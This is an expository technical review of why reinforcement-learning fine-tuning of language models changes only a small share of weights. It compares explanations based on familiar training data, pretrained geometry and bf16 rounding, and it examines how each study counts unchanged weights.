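# Sparse parameter updates in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

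## How fine-tuning changes weights and how unchanged weights are counted

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, one of the last stages in training a language model, leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the other common way of adapting a model, changes nearly all of them, although both methods can adjust every weight. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared publicly released models before and after each stage and reported that RL changed 5–30% of the weights.

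The result is puzzling because RL takes a lot of compute and can substantially improve a model at mathematics or programming. There are three competing explanations. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the result to the training text, which in RL is close to what the model already writes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, attribute it to structure that earlier training left in the weights, which steers RL updates towards particular places. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, argue that most RL updates are smaller than the spacing of the 16-bit numbers that hold the weights, so rounding hides them. Which explanation is right depends on where the training text comes from, how far one training step moves a weight, and what counts as an "unchanged" weight.

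### Where the training text comes from

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer *y* gives the probability π(*y*|*x*) of that answer to a prompt *x*. In RL, the model is called a policy. Fine-tuning shifts these probabilities in a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large body of text.

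In SFT, the training text is a fixed collection of prompts and answers that people or another model wrote. Each step adjusts the weights to increase log π(*y*|*x*) for the answers in the collection, including any that the model would almost never have produced itself.

In RL, the model writes the answers. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) scores each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running tests on the model's code. In the training runs of Zhu and colleagues, a correct final answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1.

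The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers then have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training changes the weights to raise the log-probability of answers with positive advantages and lower that of answers with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

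In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) describe both SFT and RL as maximizing an average signal over a distribution of answers. In SFT, the answers come from fixed demonstrations and the signal is the log-probability of the answer. In RL, the answers come from the current model and the signal is the reward. Because both the distribution and the signal differ, comparing an SFT model with an RL model cannot show which difference matters. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning helps separate the two. The model generates answers, a filter keeps the correct ones, and the model is then trained on those with ordinary SFT.

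On-policy data is text sampled from the current version of the model. Real systems only approximate this. Zhu and colleagues take four gradient updates for each batch of answers, so the later updates use text from a slightly older version of the model. In distributed systems, the machines that generate the answers can lag several steps behind. Offline data, by contrast, exists before training begins.

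"RL" in this literature also covers methods that train on offline data, meaning the model samples no answers during training. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses stored pairs of answers, one labeled as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as RL, along with its relatives KTO, ORPO and SimPO, which also learn from stored answers. Six of the ten RL models in their main comparison were trained with such methods.

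| Method | Who writes the training answers | What the training signal is | Label in Mukherjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model, beforehand | Probability of the given answer | SFT |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model, with wrong answers filtered out | Probability of the given answer | SFT |
| DPO | People or models, beforehand | Preference for one stored answer over another | RL |
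| GRPO | The current model, during training | Reward relative to the group | RL |

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore base their explanation on in-distribution data, a broader category than on-policy data. Training text is in-distribution when the current model already gives it high probability, whether or not the model wrote it. DPO can meet this condition if it follows SFT on the same data, which is common practice. Zhu and colleagues restrict their claims to RLVR, so a result about "RL" in one paper may not apply to the other.

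Many RL recipes also include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The objective becomes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))].

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the starting one, the averages run over answers from the current model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer twice as probable under the current model as under the reference adds log 2, about 0.69, to the average. The penalty depends on the probabilities of answers and not directly on the weights, so a large change in the weights that hardly altered the output would add almost nothing to the penalty. Several recent recipes set β to zero and rely on clipping, which removes the training incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction (often around 20%) since the model sampled the token.

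### How far one step moves a weight

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the software computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the objective would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer turns the gradient into an actual movement. The optimizer in most of these experiments is Adam, or its close variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Leaving that shrinkage aside, the size of the movement is

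Δ*w* = η · *m* / (√*v* + ε),

where *m* is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, *v* is a running average of their squares, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and η is the learning rate, a number that the experimenter chooses.

Kingma and Ba pointed out in *Adam* (2014) that the gradient's scale cancels out of this formula. If every gradient becomes a thousand times larger, *m* and √*v* both grow a thousandfold, so their ratio stays the same. A weight with a steady gradient therefore moves by about η per step whether that gradient is large or small. The step shrinks when the gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, because positive and negative values cancel in *m* but their squares do not in *v*.

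A sudden change in the gradients can produce larger steps. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step cannot exceed 10η under the default settings of the PyTorch software library, or about 1.41η under settings that several recent model developers use. A gradient sequence they designed to provoke large steps produced one of 6.57η under the default settings. They expect steps in real training to stay near η, though they did not measure the ratio *m*/√*v* during a run.

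Under Adam, a weak reward or a small gradient therefore doesn't by itself keep a weight from changing. The learning rate sets the scale of the update, and in RL it is very low: 5×10⁻⁷ in the controlled runs of Mukherjee and colleagues, 10⁻⁶ in those of Zhu and colleagues, and 3×10⁻⁶ in those of Miahi and Belilovsky. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes between 0.010 and 0.018 across five common open models, so a typical RL step changes a typical weight by roughly one part in ten thousand.

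### Two copies of each weight

Weight changes this small can be too fine for computer number formats to represent. Most training uses mixed precision, which *Mixed Precision Training* (Micikevicius et al., 2017) describes. The optimizer stores and updates the master weights in a 32-bit format (FP32). Before each pass through the network, the software makes a 16-bit copy of them for the heavy computation, because 16-bit arithmetic is faster and takes less memory. In one of the paper's tests, updating the 16-bit weights directly, without a master copy, reduced the model's accuracy by 80% in relative terms.

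In RL, the served 16-bit copy also generates the answers that the model trains on. The trainer holds and updates the master weights, while the sampler uses the served copy to generate answers, which it sends back to the trainer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, examined six open-source RL frameworks and found that all six make the served copy by rounding each master weight to the nearest 16-bit value.

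The 16-bit format is normally bfloat16, or bf16. It uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for the mantissa, which holds the digits of the number. The exponent selects an interval between two neighbouring powers of two, and the mantissa divides that interval into 128 equal steps. For a weight whose size lies between 2^*e* and 2^(*e*+1), the gap between neighbouring values is therefore 2^(*e*−7). The gap is 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16. It is always between 0.4% and 0.8% of the weight's size, so large weights have wider gaps than small ones. FP16, the older 16-bit format, has ten mantissa bits, which makes its gaps eight times smaller, but it covers a much narrower range of sizes.

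Because of rounding to the nearest value, a master weight must move by a minimum amount, set by the format, before the served value changes. A released bf16 model starts RL with every master weight exactly on the bf16 grid, so each must move by more than half the gap between neighboring bf16 values. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, puts this threshold between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size, depending on where the weight lies between consecutive powers of two.

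For a weight near 0.025, the threshold is about 6.1×10⁻⁵. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam needs about sixty steps in the same direction to cross it. The master weight accumulates these small updates. Without a master copy, each step would start again from the rounded value and the previous update would be lost. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats master weights as essential in RL but often dispensable in short SFT runs with a large learning rate.

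### Three ways of counting

Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / *n*,

where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the lists of weights before and after training, *n* is the number of weights, and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. If 200 million of a billion weights have changed, the update sparsity is 80%.

"Sparse" here describes the difference θ¹ − θ⁰, not the model. A sparse model has many weights equal to zero, which can reduce the storage or computation it needs. If an RL run alters a fifth of the weights in a model with a billion nonzero weights, the model still has a billion nonzero weights afterward. A weight counted as unchanged at the end may also have changed during training. In a run with the on-policy method PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 8% of the weights had received updates that cancelled out by the end.

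The formula does not specify when two stored numbers count as equal, and the papers use different criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues use an absolute tolerance, counting two bf16 values as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵. Zhu and colleagues use a relative tolerance, allowing a difference of up to 10⁻³ of the larger value. Both groups measure endpoint sparsity, which compares the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the final one. Miahi and Belilovsky measure per-step sparsity. They round the master weights to bf16 after every optimizer step and count the weights whose sixteen bits match those from the previous step.

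For ordinary bf16 values, the 0.1% relative tolerance used by Zhu and colleagues counts a weight as unchanged only when its stored bits are identical. Two different values in the interval from 2^*e* to 2^(*e*+1) are at least 2^(*e*−7) apart, and neither exceeds 2^(*e*+1). Their difference is therefore at least 2⁻⁸, or 0.39%, of the larger one, which exceeds the tolerance.

The absolute tolerance has no such guarantee. For a weight stored as 0.02502, the bf16 gap is about 1.2×10⁻⁴, and the next value up is 0.02515. That step is twelve times the absolute tolerance and 0.49% of the weight, so both endpoint measures register it. For a weight stored as 0.001503, the gap is only 7.6×10⁻⁶, and the next value up is 0.001511. That step is 0.5% of the weight, so the relative test registers it, but it is below 10⁻⁵, so the absolute test counts the weight as unchanged. The same can happen to any weight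 smaller than about 0.002. In each of the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, more than 5% of the weights are that small.

The absolute tolerance misses changes in these small weights, which are also the easiest to change in bf16. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, four steps in one direction move the weight at 0.001503 past its rounding threshold, while the weight at 0.02502 needs about sixty.

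Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance causes errors in both directions. A weight near 10⁻⁶ can double, passing more than a hundred bf16 values, and still count as unchanged. At 1024, where the gap between bf16 values is 8, the numbers 1024.001 and 1024.002 count as different although both round to 1024. The second error occurs only if the numbers are compared before rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models already in bf16, where both numbers would be 1024, so their figures can only overstate sparsity, by counting some changed weights as unchanged.

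How much the tolerance affects the count of unchanged weights depends on the model. Mukherjee and colleagues recomputed their figures with smaller tolerances, including 10⁻⁸, at which the test is nearly equivalent to checking for bitwise equality for all but the tiniest weights.

| Model and method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
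| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

PPO is the older on-policy algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipped objective. The choice of tolerance affects both the sparsity figures and the order of the models. The stricter test barely changes the DeepSeekMath figure but lowers the Math-Shepherd figure by 28 points, which reverses their order. Eurus 7B falls from first to third.

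Per-step sparsity differs from the share of weights that end a run where they began. Miahi and Belilovsky report per-step sparsity of about 99% over runs of 400 steps. After that many steps, 99% of the weights would remain untouched if every step changed the same 1%, but fewer than 2% would if each step changed an independently chosen random 1%. Real runs fall somewhere in between. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that by the tenth transfer of weights to the sampler in a 30-billion-parameter model, roughly three quarters of the changing positions had changed before.

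The share of weights unchanged from the starting checkpoint also falls as a run goes on. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, found that 99.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's bf16 weights were unchanged after one optimizer step and 98.8% after four. Zhu and colleagues, using the relative tolerance, report between 36% and 92% for finished RLVR models. The lowest figure is for a descendant of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model after a much longer run. Their figures differ from those of Mukherjee and colleagues partly because of the stricter test and partly because the models and lengths of training differ, but the published numbers do not show how much each factor contributes.

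The number format affects the count of unchanged weights as much as the tolerance does. Hu and colleagues measured one GRPO run in four formats. From one transfer to the next, 97.6% of the weights stayed the same in FP16, 99.4% in bf16, and 99.9% in FP8, the coarsest format. Only 0.5% of the FP32 master weights stayed the same, so nearly every weight moved.

Labels in later papers do not always show which measure was used. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) labels its column with the bf16 label that Zhu and colleagues used for their relative measure, but applies the absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.1%. For bf16 weights, that rule would be equivalent to bitwise equality, but for 32-bit weights it would count many weights that did change as unchanged. Published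 percentages of unchanged weights can be compared only if each is reported with the two checkpoints, the number format and the tolerance used to calculate it.

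## The view that RL changes few weights because its data are close to the model

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that RL changes few weights because the model mostly learns from answers to which it already assigns high probability, and learning from such answers requires little change. Their paper came out in May 2025, and they still call this explanation a conjecture in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later that year.

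### The survey of released models

In the ten released RL models of the main comparison, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same within the tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The models cover seven algorithms and several model families. Their developers allowed every weight to change and used no technique meant to limit the number of changes.

| Model | RL method | Starting model | Who writes the answers | Weights unchanged |
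|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | After SFT | People or models, beforehand | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Pretrained only | The current model | 86.0% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | After SFT | The current model | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | Pretrained only | People or models, beforehand | 76.9% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | After SFT | The current model | 68.5% |

SFT changed far more of the weights than RL did. Mukherjee and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the SFT stages of Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 70B and Eurus-2 7B, and found only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. In Tulu 3 8B, SFT left 6.8% of the weights unchanged, while the DPO stage that followed left 81.4% unchanged.

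Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast with a different test, their relative tolerance. SFT on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2.8% of the weights unchanged, while GRPO training of the resulting model on mathematics left 53.8% unchanged. The gap between the two stages is therefore not an artifact of the tolerance, although its size depends on the models and the test.

The lower end of the published range is less certain. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues list a second Mistral model trained with ORPO, in which only 53.2% of the weights stayed the same, well below the 68.5% they give as the minimum. Their main table also gives 86.5% for a Llama 3 model trained with SimPO from an instruction-tuned model, but the appendix gives 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for a related one with a different starting point. Even the lower figures are far from those for SFT.

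In the survey, larger models within a family tend to change a smaller share of their weights, as the two Tulu models show. The six offline models, which were trained on stored answers, left about 86% of their weights unchanged on average, compared with about 78% for the four on-policy models, which were trained on answers they generated. The two groups also differ in size and length of training, so this difference is only weak evidence that offline training makes updates sparser. But the offline results clearly show that an update can be sparse without sampling from the current model.

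### Where the changes fall

RL changes some weights in every layer of a language model, rather than changing a few layers and leaving the others alone. A model of this type is a stack of layers, each with several large weight matrices. Some matrices compute attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and others process each position separately. Mukherjee and colleagues counted the unchanged weights in each layer and matrix of a DPO model and a PRIME model, and found similar sparsity almost everywhere. They conclude that reproducing a fully trained model requires changes in every layer, but only to part of each.

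The exception is layer normalization, whose small weight vectors rescale the signals passing between the matrices. These vectors hardly changed. The paper doesn't explain why, but rounding could be the reason. Normalization weights usually start pretraining at 1, and bf16 values just above 1 are 128 times as far apart as those near 0.01, where a typical matrix weight lies.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to save memory in fine-tuning, restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank. Such a change can alter every entry of a matrix of 4,096 rows and still have a rank of only 16. RL altered a minority of the entries, yet the average rank of the changes was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in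 the four models tested. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that RL changes a small set of weights that can still express almost any direction of change.

The rank measurement supports a weaker conclusion than that. The update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have full rank even if only one entry changes in each row and column, which is 0.02% of the entries. If a fifth of the entries change in an irregular pattern, the update is likely to have nearly full rank. Rank also ignores size, so an update concentrated in a few directions still has full rank if there is a little noise in all the others.

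Rounding can itself give an update a high rank. If training moved every master weight in a matrix by the same small amount, the change would have rank one. But in the bf16 copy, only the smaller weights would cross their rounding thresholds, and these scattered changes would generally have a high rank. The reported figures describe the stored weights, so the change in the master weights may have a lower rank.

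### One run followed through training

Endpoint figures cannot show whether the unchanged weights stayed still throughout. To find out, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 intermediate checkpoints from the training of Eurus-2 7B with PRIME, an on-policy method that rewards intermediate reasoning steps as well as final answers. They sorted the weights into three groups:

- about 72% never changed at any checkpoint;
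- about 8% changed at some point but ended where they had started;
- about 20% differed from their starting values at the end and form the subnetwork.

An average of 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints. Mostly the same weights must have changed each time. If each of the 20 intervals had altered an independent random 7%, only about 23% of the weights would never have changed, compared with the 72% observed.

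Saved bf16 checkpoints cannot confirm either part of Mukherjee and colleagues' description, that the 72% were untouched and that the 8% received gradients that cancelled out. A weight can change and change back between two checkpoints. A master weight can also move without altering the stored value, and nearly all master weights moved in the GRPO run that Hu and colleagues measured. The PRIME split therefore counts stored values over time and doesn't show how many weights received nonzero updates from the optimizer.

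The share of unchanged weights fell during the PRIME run, more slowly towards the end, and appeared to settle at around 80%. To check whether it would keep falling in a longer run, the authors look at DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After more than 8,000 RL steps, over twenty times as many as PRIME, 86.0% of that model's weights were still unchanged. The authors conclude that the length of training matters mostly at the start. They acknowledge that every model in the survey might be severely undertrained, in which case much longer training would eventually change most weights. They think this is unlikely, and of little practical interest because RL practitioners avoid overtraining.

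The comparison with R1-Zero is weak because the model, algorithm and data differ as well as the number of steps, and the survey suggests that larger models change a smaller share of their weights. Zhu and colleagues provide a closer comparison, between two RL models descended from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint. The GRPO run on mathematics left 53.8% of the weights unchanged, and a much longer run on mixed data left 36.3% unchanged. The data and algorithm differ here too, but there is no sign of a floor near 80% in these results.

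### The KL penalty, gradient clipping and earlier SFT

RL recipes use several methods to keep a model close to its starting point, and any of them might explain why so few weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues tested one of these, the KL penalty, by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO both with and without it. 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty, and 68.8% without it. This is consistent with the survey in the main table, where the SimPO, ORPO and PRIME models were trained without a KL penalty and more than three quarters of their weights still stayed the same, whereas DeepSeekMath, which was trained with one, changed the most.

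A one-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance. But the penalty would need a much larger effect to explain the gap between RL and SFT, so the test rules it out as the main cause, at least in this setting. The form of the penalty makes this result less surprising. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so the KL term is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The penalty affects the updates only once the model's answers have drifted from the reference's.

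Gradient clipping limits the size of a single update by scaling the whole gradient down to a set limit if its length over all the weights exceeds that limit. (This is separate from the clipping of token probabilities in PPO and GRPO.) Mukherjee and colleagues report that gradient clipping also made little difference, but the only two figures they give are for runs with and without the KL term. Their claim is still plausible because Adam's steps hardly depend on the gradient's scale.

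The third possible cause of the sparsity is earlier SFT. Many developers run SFT before RL, often on the same prompts, and a model that has just learned the task may need little further change. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no SFT stage, and RL still left 86.0% of its weights unchanged. The paper concludes that earlier SFT is not a main cause.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because their own explanation relies heavily on earlier SFT to make the stored answers in DPO familiar to the model. On this account, a DPO run needs SFT first, but R1-Zero could do without it because it used GRPO, in which the model generates the answers itself.

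### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Ordinary SFT differs from RL in both its objective and its data, so Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the other two combinations, SFT on familiar data and RL (in their broad sense) on unfamiliar data. If the objective determines how many weights change, the first should change most weights and the second only a few, but if the data determine it, the reverse should happen.

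For the first combination, they used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. This left 91.2% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged. They also examined a released model trained with RAFT++, which repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and training many times, and found that 69.4% of that model's weights were unchanged. For the second combination, they used DPO without first doing SFT on the same data, and almost every weight changed.

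| Model, as the paper names it | Training | Data familiar to the model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++ | Yes | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-DPO | DPO | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | DPO | No | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7b-Beta | DPO | No | 7.7% |

In the table, sparsity varies with the training data rather than the objective, which is the best evidence for the explanation. The rejection-sampling result is the most informative: training on an SFT objective, with no reward in the loss and no negative examples, still left nine tenths of the model's weights unchanged. Any account that attributes sparsity to something specific to RL objectives has to explain this result.

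The evidence from DPO is less reliable. The paper's text discusses only the Zephyr model and gives its figure as 6.8%, but the table gives 7.7%. The table's other dense DPO result, also 6.8%, is identical to the SFT figure in the row above it, and the text describes no such run. The table also doesn't name the checkpoint from which Zephyr's change was measured. If it was the pretrained model from before an SFT stage, changes from SFT would be counted as changes from DPO. Two DPO runs from the same checkpoint, differing only in whether the answers were familiar to the model, would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include them.

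One model in the survey also fits the explanation poorly. The pretrained Mistral 7B was trained with ORPO, without SFT first, on stored answers that it had not written. By the authors' reasoning, those data should have been unfamiliar and the update dense, yet 76.9% of the weights stayed the same. The appendix model, with 53.2% of its weights unchanged, is a less extreme case. The stored answers may already have been fairly probable under the pretrained model, but the paper does not report their probability. The authors label each data set as in-distribution or not according to how it was made.

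RAFT++ poses a smaller problem for this view. It samples again after each round of training, so its data stay closer to the current model than data from a single round of rejection sampling, which all come from the starting model. Yet RAFT++ changed 30.6% of the weights and rejection sampling changed 8.8%, the opposite of what closeness alone would predict. The likely reason is that RAFT++ trained for longer. Mukherjee and colleagues name the total number of gradient updates as a second important factor, and the rejection-sampling comparison does not control for it or for the learning rate.

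### Why familiar text might need little change

According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the mechanism is that a model needs little updating when it already assigns a high probability to the training text. Some standard results about probabilities make this idea more precise.

To predict a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the training text has probability *p*, raising its score raises log *p* at a rate of 1 − *p*. This rate is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.98 and 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05. Text that the model would have written anyway consists mostly of high-probability tokens, so it produces small gradients at most positions.

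The pushes from a model's own answers also tend to cancel. Averaged over answers drawn from the model, the gradient of the log-probability is

E[∇ log π(*y*|*x*)] = Σ π(*y*|*x*) · ∇π(*y*|*x*) / π(*y*|*x*) = ∇ Σ π(*y*|*x*) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers. SFT on a model's own unfiltered answers would therefore teach it nothing on average. All the learning comes from the filter in rejection sampling, or from the differences in reward in GRPO.

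Suppose the model answers a problem correctly with probability *P*. Keeping only its correct answers gives a new distribution in which each correct answer is 1/*P* times as probable as before, so the KL divergence of this distribution from the model is log(1/*P*). If the model is right a quarter of the time, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.4, regardless of the answers' length. The divergence can be far larger for human demonstrations. If a demonstration has 300 tokens, and each is on average half as probable under the model as under the writer's own distribution, the divergence is 300 × log 2, or about 208. Most of that comes from wording and style, which don't affect whether the answer is right.

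There is a good argument that RL requires a much smaller change in what the model writes, but it doesn't show that most weights should stay unchanged. A small change in output could come from a large change in a few weights or a tiny change in all of them, and nothing in the argument favours the first. Smaller gradients alone wouldn't explain the unchanged weights either, because Adam would take steps of the same size even if familiar text made every gradient fifty times smaller.

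Adam's steps do shrink when gradients keep changing sign, so the explanation may still hold. Gradients that average close to zero, with a lot of noise from the choice of sampled answers, should change sign often. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each step's gradient with the running average of earlier gradients, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. They attribute the difference to RL's data and objective, which change whenever the model does. Whatever the cause, steps without a steady direction partly cancel out, so a master weight can finish a run within its rounding threshold. On this reading, familiar data keep the net movement small, and the number format rounds small movements to zero. The 2025 paper does not make this argument, and the comparison of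 gradients does not isolate the familiarity of the data from the other differences between SFT and RL.

The same 2026 experiments show that the data cannot fully explain why RL changes few weights. With AdamW, RL runs on mathematics, programming and synthetic puzzles left between 86.7% and 92.0% of the weights of two Qwen3 models unchanged. Repeating the runs with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) left between 99.84% and 99.99% unchanged, with similar or better test scores. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with small gradients barely move. The models learned from their own answers in both sets of runs, but switching to SGD, with the much larger learning rate it needs, reduced the number of changed weights by a factor of about eighty or more.

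### Limits and independent support

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge limits to their tests. Because RL takes a lot of compute, they varied one factor at a time, and they warn that the sparsity may result from several factors acting together. Where a controlled experiment would have taken too much compute, they used public checkpoints, often without knowing the exact training settings. They also call for a theoretical account of the sparsity but do not attempt one.

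Public checkpoints make it hard to isolate the effect of the data, because developers tend to change the learning rate and length of training along with it. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL usually runs at a lower learning rate than SFT because large updates destabilize it. In their GRPO experiments, training became unstable at learning rates above about 5×10⁻⁶. The difference in sparsity between an RL checkpoint and an SFT checkpoint therefore reflects these settings as well as the data.

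*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) does not appear to be independent confirmation of this account. Published two months after the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, it reports the same range of 5–30% changed weights across the same seven algorithms, and the same cause. It also has the same 72/8/20 split for PRIME, the same overlaps between the subnetworks of different runs, and the same test scores for models in which only the subnetwork was trained, down to the decimal. Separate training runs would not agree so exactly, and the reference list does not include Mukherjee and colleagues.

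The remaining numbers do not look like new measurements either. For the two Tulu models, Balashov reports that 76.0% and 87.6% of weights were unchanged at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, but Mukherjee and colleagues obtained those values at 10⁻⁸ and higher ones at 10⁻⁵. For the PRIME model, Balashov reports 95.2% in a table but 82–87% in the text. He writes that removing the KL penalty or gradient clipping made little difference, but gives no figures for these experiments, which he says are "not fully shown due to space". Balashov's paper restates the earlier findings and adds no independent evidence that familiar data cause sparse updates.

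## The view that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates

Zhu and colleagues, at Meta AI and the University of Texas at Austin, attribute the sparsity to the pretrained model rather than the training text. They argue that pretraining leaves a structure in the weights that directs RL updates to the same parts of the network, whatever the data or the RL algorithm. They see the large share of unchanged weights as a symptom of this lasting bias in where updates go. Their paper appeared online on 10 November 2025, six months after Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, and a NeurIPS 2025 workshop accepted a preliminary version.

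Five RL runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model changed more of the same weights than chance would predict, even though they used different data and algorithms. Zhu and colleagues infer that the starting model biases which weights change, and they offer a theory of how this bias arises.

### A survey of stored weights

They surveyed fifteen pairs of checkpoints, twelve from RL and three from SFT, and counted a bf16 weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical in both checkpoints. RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%.

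| Starting model | Training | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | Mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO | Mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | Mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | Mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | Mathematics | 79.7% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | Code | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | Mathematics | 91.7% |

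DAPO is a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty. The two Qwen3-14B runs are the most useful comparison because they started from the same model and reached similar accuracy in mathematics, so less learning does not explain why RL changed fewer weights. However, the runs may have used different learning rates or numbers of steps.

Other groups have reproduced the contrast. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured five of the same released models and got figures within one percentage point of Zhu and colleagues' results. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) studied a model from a different family, Olmo-3-7B. It found that about 1% of the stored weights were unchanged after SFT, compared with between 53% and 72% in five RL runs that started from the pretrained model.

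The range for SFT is less secure, since it comes from only three models. *Sparsity Curse* lists SFT models with 12%, 22% and 60% of their weights unchanged, so SFT does not always change nearly all of them. Five of the RL models surveyed by Zhu and colleagues started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint as the SFT model at 60%, and they left between 36% and 54% of their weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* uses the absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵, so a bitwise test would probably give a lower figure than 60%, and the order of the models could change.

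### Gate I: a limit on the size of a step

Zhu and colleagues call their explanation the Three-Gate Theory. Each gate filters the RL update. Gate I limits the update's size, Gate II constrains its direction, and Gate III determines which parts of it appear in the stored weights.

Gate I begins with the answers that an RL step aims for. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal distribution of answers is

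q̃(*y*|*x*) ∝ *q*(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where *q* is the reference distribution in the penalty. This target makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, but it introduces no answer that *q* would never produce. Zhu and colleagues treat an RL step as fitting the model to this target, and prove that for a small step

KL(π_new ‖ π_old) ≤ (1 + o(1)) · KL(q̃ ‖ π_old),

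where o(1) is a correction that shrinks to zero as the target approaches the old model. The model's answers therefore shift by no more than the distance to the target, which only reweights what the model could already write. In SFT, the demonstrations may be much further away.

A second proposition turns this limit on answers into a limit on weights. It uses the Fisher information *F*, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its weights. For a small change Δ in the weights,

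KL(π_new ‖ π_old) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

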